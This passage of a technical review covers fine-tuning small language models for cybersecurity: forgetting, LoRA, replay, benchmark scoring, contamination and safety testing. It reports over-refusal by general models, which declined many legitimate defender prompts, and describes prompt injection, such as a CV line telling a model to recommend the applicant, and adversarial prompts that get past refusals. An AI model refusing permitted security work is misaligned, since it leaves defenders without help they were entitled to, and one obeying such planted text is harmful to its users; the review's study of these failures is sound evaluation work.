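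A third pass over the data at a low learning rate raised scores slightly, but not to the level reached by two passes at a higher rate. Forgetting began early in training, so stopping sooner would not have fixed a run with badly chosen settings. Most of the losses were on tasks where the model had to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly steady.

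These results make it hard to generalise from the most alarming figures. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning cut general scores by 33.2 points on average. In one case, mathematical accuracy rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following instructions about format. Gentler training settings might have avoided some of these losses.

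A lower score does not always mean that a model has lost the ability. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on text that lacked some of its rules. The old behaviour vanished quickly, but the internal representations behind it deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. If real models behave the same way, a short repair could restore much of the lost performance.

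Joshi, Srebro and Malach also propose a way to choose settings with fewer training runs. They start with the smallest batch and a middling learning rate. If the average score on old abilities drops by more than 2 points, they try a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one. They keep the run with the best sum of gain and retention. On three tasks this took four runs instead of 21. It found the best setting on two tasks and fell 2.72 points short on the third.

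### Whether LoRA forgets less

LoRA has a reputation for protecting old abilities, and some of the evidence supports it. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on several tasks in a row. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full training and 0.6% with LoRA. But the LoRA models had learned less, and their final average accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 64.5% for full training.

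When a model learns as much with LoRA as with full training, it can also forget as much. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), with full training, a small Qwen model learned 191 new answers on a medical test and forgot 264 old ones. With LoRA, it learned 193 and forgot 286.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) explains much of the disagreement. Biderman and colleagues had concluded in 2024 that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full training, but they compared the two only at the learning rate that was best for learning. Liu and colleagues reproduced that result and then tried other rates. For every LoRA run, they found a full-training run that learned at least as much and forgot less, provided that full training used the same optimiser (the rule that turns slopes into weight updates) as the original pretraining. They tested the small GPT-2 and the 7-billion-weight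 Llama 2, both old models, so the result may not hold for every current model.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. Among methods that train only a small part of a model, LoRA is a sound choice. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six of them, and LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. The best reason to use LoRA is still its lower cost, and a developer who relies on it to protect a model's old abilities should still measure them.

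### Replay

Replay gives the training program a reason to preserve old behaviour. The simplest form mixes general text into the new data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, write it as

L_total = L_new + λ L_replay,

where λ sets how much the old material counts. L_replay can be the ordinary next-token loss on old text. It can also be a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities on that text move away from those of the original model.

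Developers rarely have the original pretraining text, but the model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document, and it produced medical abstracts, fairy tales and program code. They then trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. With a KL penalty on the text it had generated, the model learned Verilog and forgot almost nothing. The penalty worked just as well on general text collected for another model, OLMo 3. Training on that text with the plain next-token loss caused more forgetting than using no replay, presumably because the model had to learn a second unfamiliar collection.

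Replay also allows a higher learning rate, which saves time. The model's capacity limits what replay can do. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on 17,000 tokens per weight, until it had little spare capacity, and it could then learn Spanish only by losing English. Larger models trained on less text had capacity for both. Developers now train small models on very large amounts of text, so an 8-billion-weight model may have less spare capacity than its size suggests.

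Ovadia and colleagues mixed existing general instruction data into their training, where it made up 4.1% of the tokens in mid-training and 77% in supervised fine-tuning. Their model averaged 85.8 on four general tests, compared with 82.5 for the standard Qwen3-8B, though the score for following instructions fell from 90.0 to 88.5. They credit the general data for the model's performance on these tests, but they did not train a version without it, so the size of its effect is unknown.

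Some researchers think supervised fine-tuning causes forgetting because it makes a model imitate text it would not have written. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that imitating the style of correct answers can disturb older predictions, while reinforcement learning avoids this. Joshi, Srebro and Malach doubt that this effect matters as much in practice. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answer and learns from a copy of itself that has seen the solution. With careful settings, the two methods performed similarly on chemistry and tool use. On American bar exam questions, self-distillation was clearly better. It gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 to forgetting, while ordinary fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9.

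### Does fine-tuning add facts?

Many researchers suspect that fine-tuning mostly redirects what a model already knows. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) describe this more precisely in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They asked a small Qwen model factual questions in many ways and sorted the facts into those it always got right and those it never got right. They then trained it on 8,000 of each and tested it on other facts it had known before the training.

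In the first pass or two, the model learned how to answer such questions, which is redirection, and its accuracy on the held-back facts peaked at 93%. It learned the unfamiliar facts only afterwards, and as it did, it began giving wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly before.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Old facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
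| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, on familiar facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |

Fine-tuning can therefore add facts, but the model loses about 15 points from its peak. Kaplan and colleagues reduced this drop by saving a copy of the model after one pass over familiar facts and penalising later training for moving away from that copy's predictions. The model learned almost as many new facts as without the penalty and lost only about 2 points. LoRA did not help nearly as much at any rank they tried.

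Similar names seem to cause most of the damage. When the researchers taught the model 10,000 invented places with city-like names, such as "Bergadena", it lost 10.3 points on real cities. With random identifiers it lost 2.1. At a million places the losses were 39 points and at most 4. In their account, a model stores a fact by linking the representation of a name to an answer. An update for a new name shifts the answer for an old one by roughly

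learning rate × overlap between the two names × push towards the new answer.

By that reasoning, CVE codes should interfere with one another, since they share most of their characters, though the experiment covered only places.

Unfamiliar facts are most harmful when they fill a whole category. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used invented biographies with four kinds of fact, such as a person's university. When every training example of one kind was new to the model, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half, and the errors spread to real-world questions. Keeping some familiar examples of the same kind reduced the drop. The model's attention had shifted away from the person's name and towards the wording around it. Adding a small amount of familiar material late in training repaired much of the damage.

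A security team could easily recreate the harmful case by fine-tuning a model on a year of new vulnerabilities, all unknown to the model. This is another reason to supply recent facts in the prompt.

### A worked choice of stages

Suppose a team has 50 million words of security text, 5,000 solved tasks and one machine with eight processors. It can first set aside 500 tasks and the records behind them, and never train on either. Before training, it asks the model several times for the facts that each of the other 4,500 tasks relies on. If the model never gets a task's facts right, the team adds the relevant record to that task's request.

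The next experiment is the cheapest. It is supervised fine-tuning of an instruction-tuned model of about 8 billion weights, using LoRA and mixing in some general examples. If the answers average 300 tokens, they total about 1.35 million tokens, which hold at most about 1.35 million bits at Thinking Machines' rate of one bit per token. Rank 16 across all layers adds about 44 million weights, which can store about 88 million bits at two bits each, more than enough for the answers. Two passes over the data at each of four learning rates should show whether training on the tasks alone is enough.

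If the model still misreads terms or reasons badly across many tasks, the 50 million words become useful. They amount to perhaps 65 to 75 million tokens, little more than a hundredth of what Foundation-Sec-8B used, so continued pretraining on the raw text would probably achieve little. But Ovadia and colleagues started with nearly the same amount of text and rewrote it for mid-training. A similar rewriting would produce about a billion tokens, and two passes took their smaller model 2 hours and 10 minutes on a machine like the team's. Rank 16 might be too small for a billion tokens, which could hold up to a billion bits, although the true figure is surely much lower because paraphrases repeat the same information. Since the team has the hardware, it can train all the weights, with about 5% general text in the mix, and then repeat the supervised stage.

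The team could also start again from a base model. Ovadia and colleagues tried both approaches at this size, and the base model scored 1.8 points higher after supervised fine-tuning. But they trained it on 1.9 million general instruction examples, and this team would also have to teach it to refuse. A 1.8-point gain hardly justifies that work for a first attempt.

Reinforcement learning makes sense as the last step, and only for tasks that a program can mark, such as assigning CWE codes and CVSS strings. The team can have the trained model try each task eight times and drop the tasks it always or never solves, since it would learn nothing from them. Preference optimisation can wait until analysts have compared enough of the model's answers to supply the training pairs.

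## What specialisation gains in cybersecurity, and how to check the scores

Five security models published in 2025 and 2026 show what these training stages can achieve. Each has a version with 8 billion weights, and they differ mainly in their training data and in which stages their developers used.

### Five recipes

| Model | Starting model | Security data | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primus (Trend Micro) | Llama 3.1 8B | Nearly 2 billion tokens from MITRE, Wikipedia, security companies and threat reports | Continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning |
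| Foundation-Sec-8B (Cisco) | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 billion tokens from the web | Continued pretraining; a chat version adds supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation |
| CyberPal 2.0 (IBM) | Qwen3 with 4, 8 or 14 billion weights, or gpt-oss-20b | Worked answers based on a set of 403,000 examples | Supervised fine-tuning |
| RedSage | Qwen3 8B | A large body of raw text, plus conversations generated by AI agents | Continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation |
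| MiST (Dream) | Qwen3 8B or 32B | 936 million tokens of rewritten text and 352 million of conversations | Mid-training, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation |

Developers disagree about which training stage should supply the security knowledge. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, relied on continued pretraining. They kept security material to a minimum when they turned Foundation-Sec-8B into a chat model, because new facts in fine-tuning can lead a model to invent answers. Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, instead put all the security material for CyberPal 2.0 into supervised fine-tuning.

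Levi and colleagues started with questions that mostly had short, templated answers. Experts and a language model together set out the steps of a good answer for each of 105 kinds of task. For example, an answer about defences against an attack pattern has to describe the pattern, discuss the obstacles an attacker might meet, explain how each known defence works, and summarise. A model then searched the web or a supplied document for evidence and rewrote each original answer to follow these steps.

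They measured each step's contribution on the 4-billion-weight version. The general Qwen3-4B averaged 65.2 on nine security tests. Training on the original short answers raised the average to 68.6, and rewriting those answers in general-purpose formats raised it to 70.0. The full method reached 72.7, or 71.1 without the search. Nearly half of the full gain therefore came from training on the original short answers.

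MiST also does better with a mixture of texts. When Ovadia and colleagues mid-trained on only one of their four kinds of rewritten text, the mean security score was between 58.7 and 60.3, compared with 62.4 for all four. MiST outscored continued pretraining on more than twice as many tokens of mostly raw text, followed by the same fine-tuning. This suggests that in a field with little text, presentation matters more than quantity.

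Starting from a base model can help by more than the 1.8 points that Ovadia and colleagues found. In a small trial by Levi and colleagues, the model that started from the base version of Qwen3-8B averaged 76.0 across three tests, while the one that started from the instruction-tuned version averaged 66.5. Their scores for naming a vulnerability's CWE code were 86.0 and 65.1.

### What the tests ask

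Most published scores come from a few benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with official answers. *CTIBench* covers threat intelligence. Its most widely used parts are 2,500 multiple-choice questions and a task in which the model reads vulnerability descriptions and names the CWE code for each. SecEval has 2,189 multiple-choice questions, some with several correct options, which GPT-4 wrote from textbooks and official documentation.

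PrimeVul includes pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both versions correctly. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right on average. MiST-8B scores 14.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini 8.4%, both below chance, probably because models tend to give both versions the same verdict.

*AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) extends CTIBench with newer questions and a task on choosing defences. In one of its six tasks, attack technique extraction (ATE), the model reads a short scenario and names the one ATT&CK technique behind it. In a sample item, an intruder with administrator rights on a Windows server stops the security software and changes its settings so that scanning does not resume after a restart. The intruder then exempts a folder from scanning and switches off event logging before running a malicious program. The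 correct answer is T1562, the code for impairing defences.

The task tests memory for codes as well as comprehension, so a model that replies "the attacker is disabling the defences" without giving the code scores zero, even though it has understood the scenario. CTIBench uses the same abbreviation for a different task, in which the model must list every technique in a text, so the two scores are not comparable.

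Severity scores can mislead too. AthenaBench converts the average error into a percentage:

score = 1 − average error / 7.7,

where 7.7 is the range of severities in the data. Qwen3-8B scores 82.6% and GPT-5 85.4%, which looks like near-mastery. But 82.6% means an average error of 1.3 points on a ten-point scale, enough to turn a "high" severity into a "critical" one.

### Scores under equal conditions

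Ovadia and colleagues ran general and specialised models on the same 13 tests, five times each. They switched off any separate reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. The table shows scores on four of the tests and the mean across all 13. The MiST-8B scores are for the model after supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | CWE codes (CTIBench) | ATE | Naming the attacker | General security questions | Mean |
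|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5 | 9.4 | 15.0 | 78.0 | 48.6 |
| Primus-8B | 67.2 | 30.6 | 21.4 | 82.2 | 50.6 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B (chat) | 67.9 | 37.3 | 26.4 | 78.6 | 53.5 |
| RedSage-8B | 73.2 | 51.6 | 22.8 | 82.4 | 56.5 |
| CyberPal 2.0 20B | 72.8 | 57.0 | 19.6 | 82.2 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73.1 | 53.2 | 29.8 | 86.0 | 61.2 |
| MiST-8B | 74.1 | 60.2 | 23.8 | 82.8 | 62.4 |

MiST-8B scored 13.8 points higher than Qwen3-8B, and ATE alone accounts for 28% of that gain. The score on another AthenaBench task, choosing defences by their ATT&CK codes, rose from 5.5 to 29.4, and the two tasks together account for 42% of the gain. Qwen3-8B probably scored low on ATE because it had not learned the codes, which appeared many times in MiST's training data. Formatting is a less likely cause, because AthenaBench's knowledge questions require the same kind of final answer line and Qwen3-8B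 scored 75.2 on those.

The general security questions are the computer security part of MMLU, and there are only 100 of them. MiST's rise from 78.0 to 82.8 amounts to about five more correct answers. The sampling error of a score p on n questions is roughly

√(p(1 − p) / n),

which for 80% on 100 questions is 4 points. Running the test five times doesn't help, because the questions stay the same. The gain on this test could easily be chance, while the gain of 50.8 points on the 500 ATE questions could not.

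Mid-training accounts for only part of the improvement. The copy without it scored 57.6, which is 9.0 points above Qwen3-8B, and mid-training added another 4.8. The fine-tuning data included both security conversations and general instructions, so some of the 9.0 points may come from better general training. Primus and Foundation-Sec-8B started from Llama, so the differences between their scores and Qwen3-8B's in the table do not measure what specialisation added.

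MiST-8B's 1.2-point lead over GPT-5.4-mini applies only with reasoning switched off, and reasoning can make a large difference. In Levi and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B named the right CWE code 63.3% of the time with reasoning on, compared with 53.5% in the table, although the two teams also used different prompts and question sets.

MiST-8B kept its general skills in the four tests that Ovadia and colleagues ran, but nearly all of its 3.3-point average lead over Qwen3-8B came from one test of school science, where the score rose from 77.1 to 89.8. School mathematics went from 89.7 to 90.0 and MMLU from 73.4 to 74.9. The larger MiST shows the same pattern, with a mean of 90.7 compared with 89.1 for Qwen3-32B. None of the four tests involves writing a program, a skill that fine-tuning often harms.

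Developers also report gains in different units. Kassianik and colleagues reported Foundation-Sec-8B's 9-point gain in naming CWE codes as 14.29%, which is relative to the original score of 63. Primus's reported gain of 15.88% is probably also relative. Weerawardhena and colleagues compared the further-pretrained Primus with Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on six security tests. Primus scored 0.6 points higher on average. Its largest gain was 8.1 points, for CWE codes, and it did worse on three of the tests.

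### How marking changes a score

CyberPal 2.0 20B scored 87.4 for naming CWE codes when its developers, Levi and colleagues, tested it, and 72.8 when Ovadia and colleagues did. Both scores could be right, because the tests differed. Levi and colleagues used about 2,000 descriptions and a prompt that leads the model through reasoning steps, while Ovadia and colleagues used 1,000 descriptions and the benchmark's own prompt. But the 14.6-point difference is larger than most of the gains developers report for specialisation.

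Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, examined this problem in eight security benchmarks with ten models. They treat a score as the result of a chain of steps:

score = aggregate(mark(generate(model, prompt(questions)))).

The same model can score differently if any step of the test changes. SecEval's software limits answers to five tokens, but the server that ran GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3%, because some letters in the error messages were counted as correct answers. With the limit raised to 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

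Similar faults affected the scores of specialised models. CyberMetric, another multiple-choice test, has a placeholder in its prompt that made Foundation-Sec-8B and the 70-billion-weight Primus return mostly empty answers. The smaller Primus scored 0.3% on RedSage's own benchmark when the marking program required an exact match, and 80.0% when it accepted any reply that began with the right answer. Changing the prompt style moved ATE scores by up to 40 points, because the marking program reads only the last line of a reply and a model that reasons first may not name the technique there.

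Ignoring unreadable answers can also inflate a score. The official CTIBench scoring program could read only two of Google's Gemma 4's replies to the 1,000 questions about CWE codes. Both were correct, and the program ignores replies it can't read, so it reported 100%. Counting the unreadable replies as wrong gives 0.2%. When Berriche and colleagues used a language model to find the answers in the replies, and standardised the other steps, Gemma scored 70.9%.

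Under standardised conditions, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. All four specialised models fell three to seven places on the MMLU computer security questions. Berriche and colleagues do not claim that their marking method is the only correct one, since some choices, such as whether to give partial credit, depend on what a benchmark is for. They also used an automated checker to examine 998 questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer key, and it found the key wrong in 238.

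Adding tests may add little evidence if they measure the same ability. Across 23 tasks, a single underlying dimension explained 95.25% of the variation in scores, so most tasks ranked the models by much the same general strength. A mean over 13 tests is therefore weaker evidence than 13 independent results would be.

To measure what specialisation added, a developer can run the starting model and the specialised model with the same prompts and token limits, mark the answers with the same program, and count unreadable ones as wrong. In Ovadia and colleagues' results, the 70-billion-weight Primus scored 52.7 on ATE but 2.2 for naming attackers, where the smaller Primus scored 21.4. That looks more like a problem with the form of its answers than a lack of knowledge. Reading fifty raw replies from each model would expose most faults of this kind.

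### Contamination

A test also overstates a model's ability if the questions, or close copies of them, were in its training data, a problem called contamination. This is especially likely in security because test writers and model developers use the same public catalogues. For example, CTIBench takes vulnerability descriptions and their CWE codes from public records, so training on those records gives a model both the questions and the answers.

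In an extreme case, Weerawardhena and colleagues found exact matches for 83.1% of CTIBench's CWE questions in Primus's reasoning data. Trend Micro's team had disclosed that it built the data from CTIBench tasks, but a CTIBench score for a model trained on that data still means little. Levi and colleagues left those scores out of their comparison.

Ovadia and colleagues took three precautions with MiST. They removed the vulnerability records that CTIBench uses from their source texts, along with code whose fixes appear in PrimeVul's test and validation sets. They generated no multiple-choice questions, so that the model would not learn the tests' format. A program also converted the training text to lower case, stripped the punctuation, and discarded any example that shared 13 consecutive words with a test item. Together, the precautions removed about 3.78% of the candidate examples for mid-training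 and supervised fine-tuning.

The word filter catches copying but misses paraphrase, and MiST's mid-training text is largely paraphrase. For ATE, Alam and colleagues had GPT-5 turn each technique's ATT&CK entry into a scenario. For MiST, Ovadia and colleagues had a Qwen model turn ATT&CK entries into textbook chapters and questions. A chapter explaining that intruders switch off security tools (T1562) and a scenario in which an intruder does so may not share 13 words in a row, even though both come from the same entry. The precautions removed the source records for CTIBench and PrimeVul but left the ATT&CK entries in place.

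Whether this counts as contamination is a matter of judgement. An analyst also studies the catalogue before using it, and knowledge of the catalogue's techniques is useful in a model. But the ATE score shows that MiST recognises catalogue entries in new wording. It is weaker evidence of how well the model would recognise a technique in a messy account of a real break-in.

Searching training data for test questions by meaning instead of exact wording produces false alarms, because security texts share so much vocabulary that unrelated passages look alike. When Weerawardhena and colleagues compared CyberMetric questions with Tülu 3, a general instruction dataset, this kind of search flagged 28% of the questions, but only 0.6% remained after a language model checked the matches.

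Recent questions offer better protection if they are newer than the model's training text. Alam and colleagues took their vulnerability questions from records published between January and July 2025, which suits a model trained before then but not necessarily a later one. For the ATT&CK tasks, they accepted any technique that MITRE had created or modified since January 2024, so an old technique counts as recent if MITRE has edited its entry since then.

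### Retrieval, larger models and small classifiers

Specialisation has to be compared with alternatives that cost less or perform better. One is to let a model look up documents when it receives a question. Alam and colleagues tested GPT-5 with and without web search on three AthenaBench tasks. Their results appear below with the scores that Ovadia and colleagues reported for MiST-8B on the same tasks.

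| | ATE | Choosing defences | Naming the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8 | 5.5 | 16.0 |
| MiST-8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 60.2 | 29.4 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | 76.0 | 32.6 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 79.6 | 51.9 | 63.0 |

The two teams used different settings, and GPT-5 had its reasoning on, but their scores for Qwen3-8B differ by at most 2.4 points on these tasks. Specialisation improved the small model a lot on ATE but much less on naming attackers. Search showed the opposite pattern for GPT-5, helping little where the model had already learned the catalogue and a great deal where the answer depended on details in particular documents.

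Some of the benefit of search comes from finding the source of the expected answer. In one scenario, an intruder connects a small remote-control device between a computer and its keyboard. GPT-5 alone recommended dividing the network into separate parts. With search, it found the ATT&CK page for the technique and gave the listed defence, restricting new hardware. Looking up the page is the right way for an analyst to get the catalogue's advice. The result for naming attackers is less reassuring, because Alam and colleagues wrote those questions from public reports that a search may find, and no such report exists on the first day of a new attack.

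Another benchmark, *CTIConnect* (2025), covers retrieval across CVE, CWE, ATT&CK and CAPEC, a catalogue of attack patterns. The most useful test for a security team would compare one small model with specialisation, with retrieval, and with both. The AthenaBench results can't replace that test, because GPT-5 may make far better use of search results than an 8-billion-weight model can.

A larger general model is the simplest alternative for a team that can use one. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 averaged 48.6 with 8 billion weights, 54.6 with 32 billion and 58.1 with 235 billion. MiST-8B scored above all three, so on these tests specialisation raised the score more than a nearly thirtyfold increase in size did. But the advantage hardly grows with the size of the specialised model, since MiST-32B reached only 62.9 at the same stage. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and its successors are stronger,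 so the best general models are probably further ahead of small specialised ones than the table suggests.

Combining retrieval with a strong general model also works. Google's Sec-Gemini combines a Gemini model with live threat intelligence, and Kassianik and colleagues list it at 86.1% for naming CWE codes, 14.1 points above Foundation-Sec-8B. But Google gave few people access to it, and a team on an isolated network could not have used it.

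A much smaller model may be enough for a single narrow task, such as labelling a backlog of vulnerabilities. *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification* (2026) describes a classifier with 125 million weights, trained only to assign CWE codes. It was right on 75.6% of CTIBench's newer descriptions, compared with 75.3% for a reasoning version of Foundation-Sec-8B, which is 64 times as large. With 1,000 questions, that difference is too small to show that either is better. The classifier cannot explain its choices or do other tasks.

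### Work that the tests leave out

A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, but an analyst facing an alert has to decide which logs to open, which strings matter and when there is enough evidence. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) comes closer to that work by testing models on sorting incoming reports, searching more deeply for evidence, and drafting an account of who carried out an attack and how it succeeded.

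The gains shrink when the tests use real reports. CyberPal 2.0 8B beat Qwen3-8B by an average of 14.4 points on nine benchmarks, but by only 4.3 points when Levi and colleagues gave both models threat reports and asked them to choose the ATT&CK technique from a list. On CyberSOCEval, whose questions about full reports can have several correct options, CyberPal 8B chose exactly the right set less often than Qwen3-8B (38.6% against 42.9%). Its answers were still closer to the right set on average, scoring 65.6 against 58.6 on the measure that gives partial credit. GPT-4o, an older general model, did better than both on each measure, with 53.6% and 73.2.

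The benchmarks also cover the field unevenly. When Levi and colleagues sorted the questions in their benchmarks by topic, they assigned 5,723 to application security and 334 to cloud security, with some questions under several topics. Berriche and colleagues found that more than 95% of the questions in four of their eight benchmarks tested knowledge rather than analysis. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) criticises AthenaBench's scenarios as too technical for police officers who respond first to an incident.

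Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not comprehensively test MiST on logs, incident triage, tool use or long autonomous tasks. The knowledge tests also do not include harmful requests, which they covered in a separate safety test.

Open-ended questions can fill part of the gap if the marking is sound. Levi and colleagues had thirty security experts write 115 of them and used OpenAI's o3 model to judge pairs of answers. Its verdicts matched those of human experts in 80% of cases, and in over 90% when it also received documents the experts had chosen for the question. A team could do the same with the tasks it set aside before training, giving the judge model the original case files and having analysts check a sample of its verdicts. The team could show the judge model each pair of answers in both orders, because such models can favour whichever comes first. It could also record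 how long analysts take to correct each answer, to see whether the specialised model saves work.

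## Testing whether safety behaviour has changed

A developer can test whether specialisation has changed a model's refusals by sending it the same harmful and legitimate requests before and after training. Small choices in the test set-up can change the result as much as the training does, so it helps to settle them first.

### Harmful compliance, safe responses and over-refusal

If a model answers h of n harmful requests instead of refusing them, its harmful-compliance rate is h/n. Many papers call this the attack success rate, even when the researchers made the requests directly, without using an attack.

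The safe-response rate is the share of answers that a judge, which may be a rule or a model, classifies as harmless. If the judge uses only two labels, this rate is 1 minus the harmful-compliance rate. It differs from the share of explicit refusals because a model can apologise and then help anyway. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports both figures for eight models. Qwen3-8B gave safe answers to 99.0% of harmful requests and explicitly refused 98.3%. For Pangu-Embedded-7B in reasoning mode, the figures were 75.0% and 86.2%, so at least 11% of its answers were classified as both refusals and unsafe.

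The over-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses. A developer needs to measure it alongside the harmful-compliance rate, because a model that refuses everything would have a harmful-compliance rate of zero but be useless.

### The comparison model and its settings

If specialisation started from an instruction-tuned model, that model is the natural comparison. A base model has no trained refusals to lose, so a developer who started from one needs a different comparison. Comparing the specialised model with the official instruction-tuned model of the same family shows what users would gain or lose by switching to the specialised one. Comparing it with a copy of the base model given the same general instruction training but no security text isolates the effect of that text. Ovadia and colleagues built a copy without mid-training to measure gains in knowledge,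 and a similar copy could be used to measure changes in safety behaviour.

Both the original and the specialised model need the prompt format they learned in training, including the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) reports that leaving out these markers raised harmful compliance by 7 to 30 points in Llama 2 and Gemma models but hardly changed it in Llama 3 models. A developer who used the markers for only one model could mistake this effect for damage from training.

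Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. Testing at zero gives more consistent results but can mislead. A model that complies with a request 60% of the time at its normal temperature may comply every time at zero, and one that complies 40% of the time may never comply. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In his idealised true-or-false test, setting it to zero triples the part of the variance that repeated sampling cannot remove. Testing at the settings that users will have makes more sense.

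Models with a reasoning mode need testing with it on and off. Jerry Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share grew. But reasoning does not always make a model look safer. In the eight-model comparison, Qwen3-8B responded safely 97.3% of the time with reasoning and 99.0% without.

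### Harmful requests

SORRY-Bench has 440 harmful requests, ten in each of 44 categories. Xie and colleagues count an answer as compliance if it gives substantial help with the request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning. The categories range from serious crimes to legal advice, which most models give freely. The total score therefore does not show how often a model helps with serious crimes, and a rise may come from one mild category. The benchmark also includes 20 reworded versions of each request. Rewording the requests in technical terms raised compliance by 8 to 19 points in all eight models tested this way, so that version is especially relevant to a model specialised in technical language.

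HarmBench covers several kinds of harm, including cybercrime, misinformation and chemical weapons. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench's main purpose as measuring whether a model keeps refusing under adversarial pressure, such as prompts optimised to get past its refusals. Studies of fine-tuning often use only HarmBench's plain requests, which test whether a model refuses when asked directly. A model can do well on these and still be easy to trick with adversarial prompts.

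*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) presents a security test based on ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker techniques. Security engineers wrote sentence fragments that give a role, a context and a technique. A program combined the fragments, and a Llama model rewrote the results into 1,000 prompts, 100 in each of ten categories. The score is the share of answers that would help an attacker.

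This score partly measures skill. Code Llama models complied more often than Llama 2 models, and Bhatt and colleagues suspect that Code Llama's greater coding ability was part of the reason. Specialisation is meant to make a model's security answers more useful, so it could raise the score even if the model were no more willing to help. Counting explicit refusals separately would help to distinguish skill from willingness.

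### Legitimate requests that look harmful

Many of the CyberSecEval prompts could come from a defender. Attackers and defenders both routinely scan networks for open ports, for example. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) therefore added an over-refusal test, using harmless security requests that a model might mistake for malicious ones. Several models refused fewer than 15% of these requests. CodeLlama-70B refused 70%, so its low compliance with attack requests is weak evidence that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

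The borderline requests that test writers invent may differ from what a team's own users ask. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 prompts that students had written while defending live systems in a US cyber defence competition. Every prompt was legitimate, but three general models refused 12.2% overall. They refused 43.8% of prompts about system hardening (closing weak points in a system's configuration), 34.3% of those about malware analysis and none about log analysis. They also refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

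Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of prompts that said the work was authorised, but 13.7% after the prompts were reworded to remove that statement. These rates count vague answers as refusals and come from 2024 models, so they may not hold for current ones. Even so, the competition prompts are closer to a security team's real work than an invented list is.

A team building its own test set has to decide which requests are legitimate. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose judging the technical content instead of the user's stated intent. They consider how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm the attack could do, how complex the work is, how much the answer helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. Two analysts could independently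 label each request on these points and set aside the requests they disagree on.

### Other properties that papers call safety

Resisting manipulated input and refusing harmful requests are separate abilities. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. For example, a job applicant might add a line to a CV telling the model to recommend them. The employer's request to review the CV is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse it. In CyberSecEval 2, such attacks succeeded 26% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. A security model routinely reads phishing emails and attackers' files, so it also needs a prompt injection test, scored separately from refusal.

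Factual accuracy can also change independently of harmful compliance. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) measured accuracy with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. After training on legal text, Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.2 points higher on TruthfulQA, but its harmful compliance also rose by 1.7 points, and a combined "safety" score would have hidden both changes.

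### How much a random seed can matter

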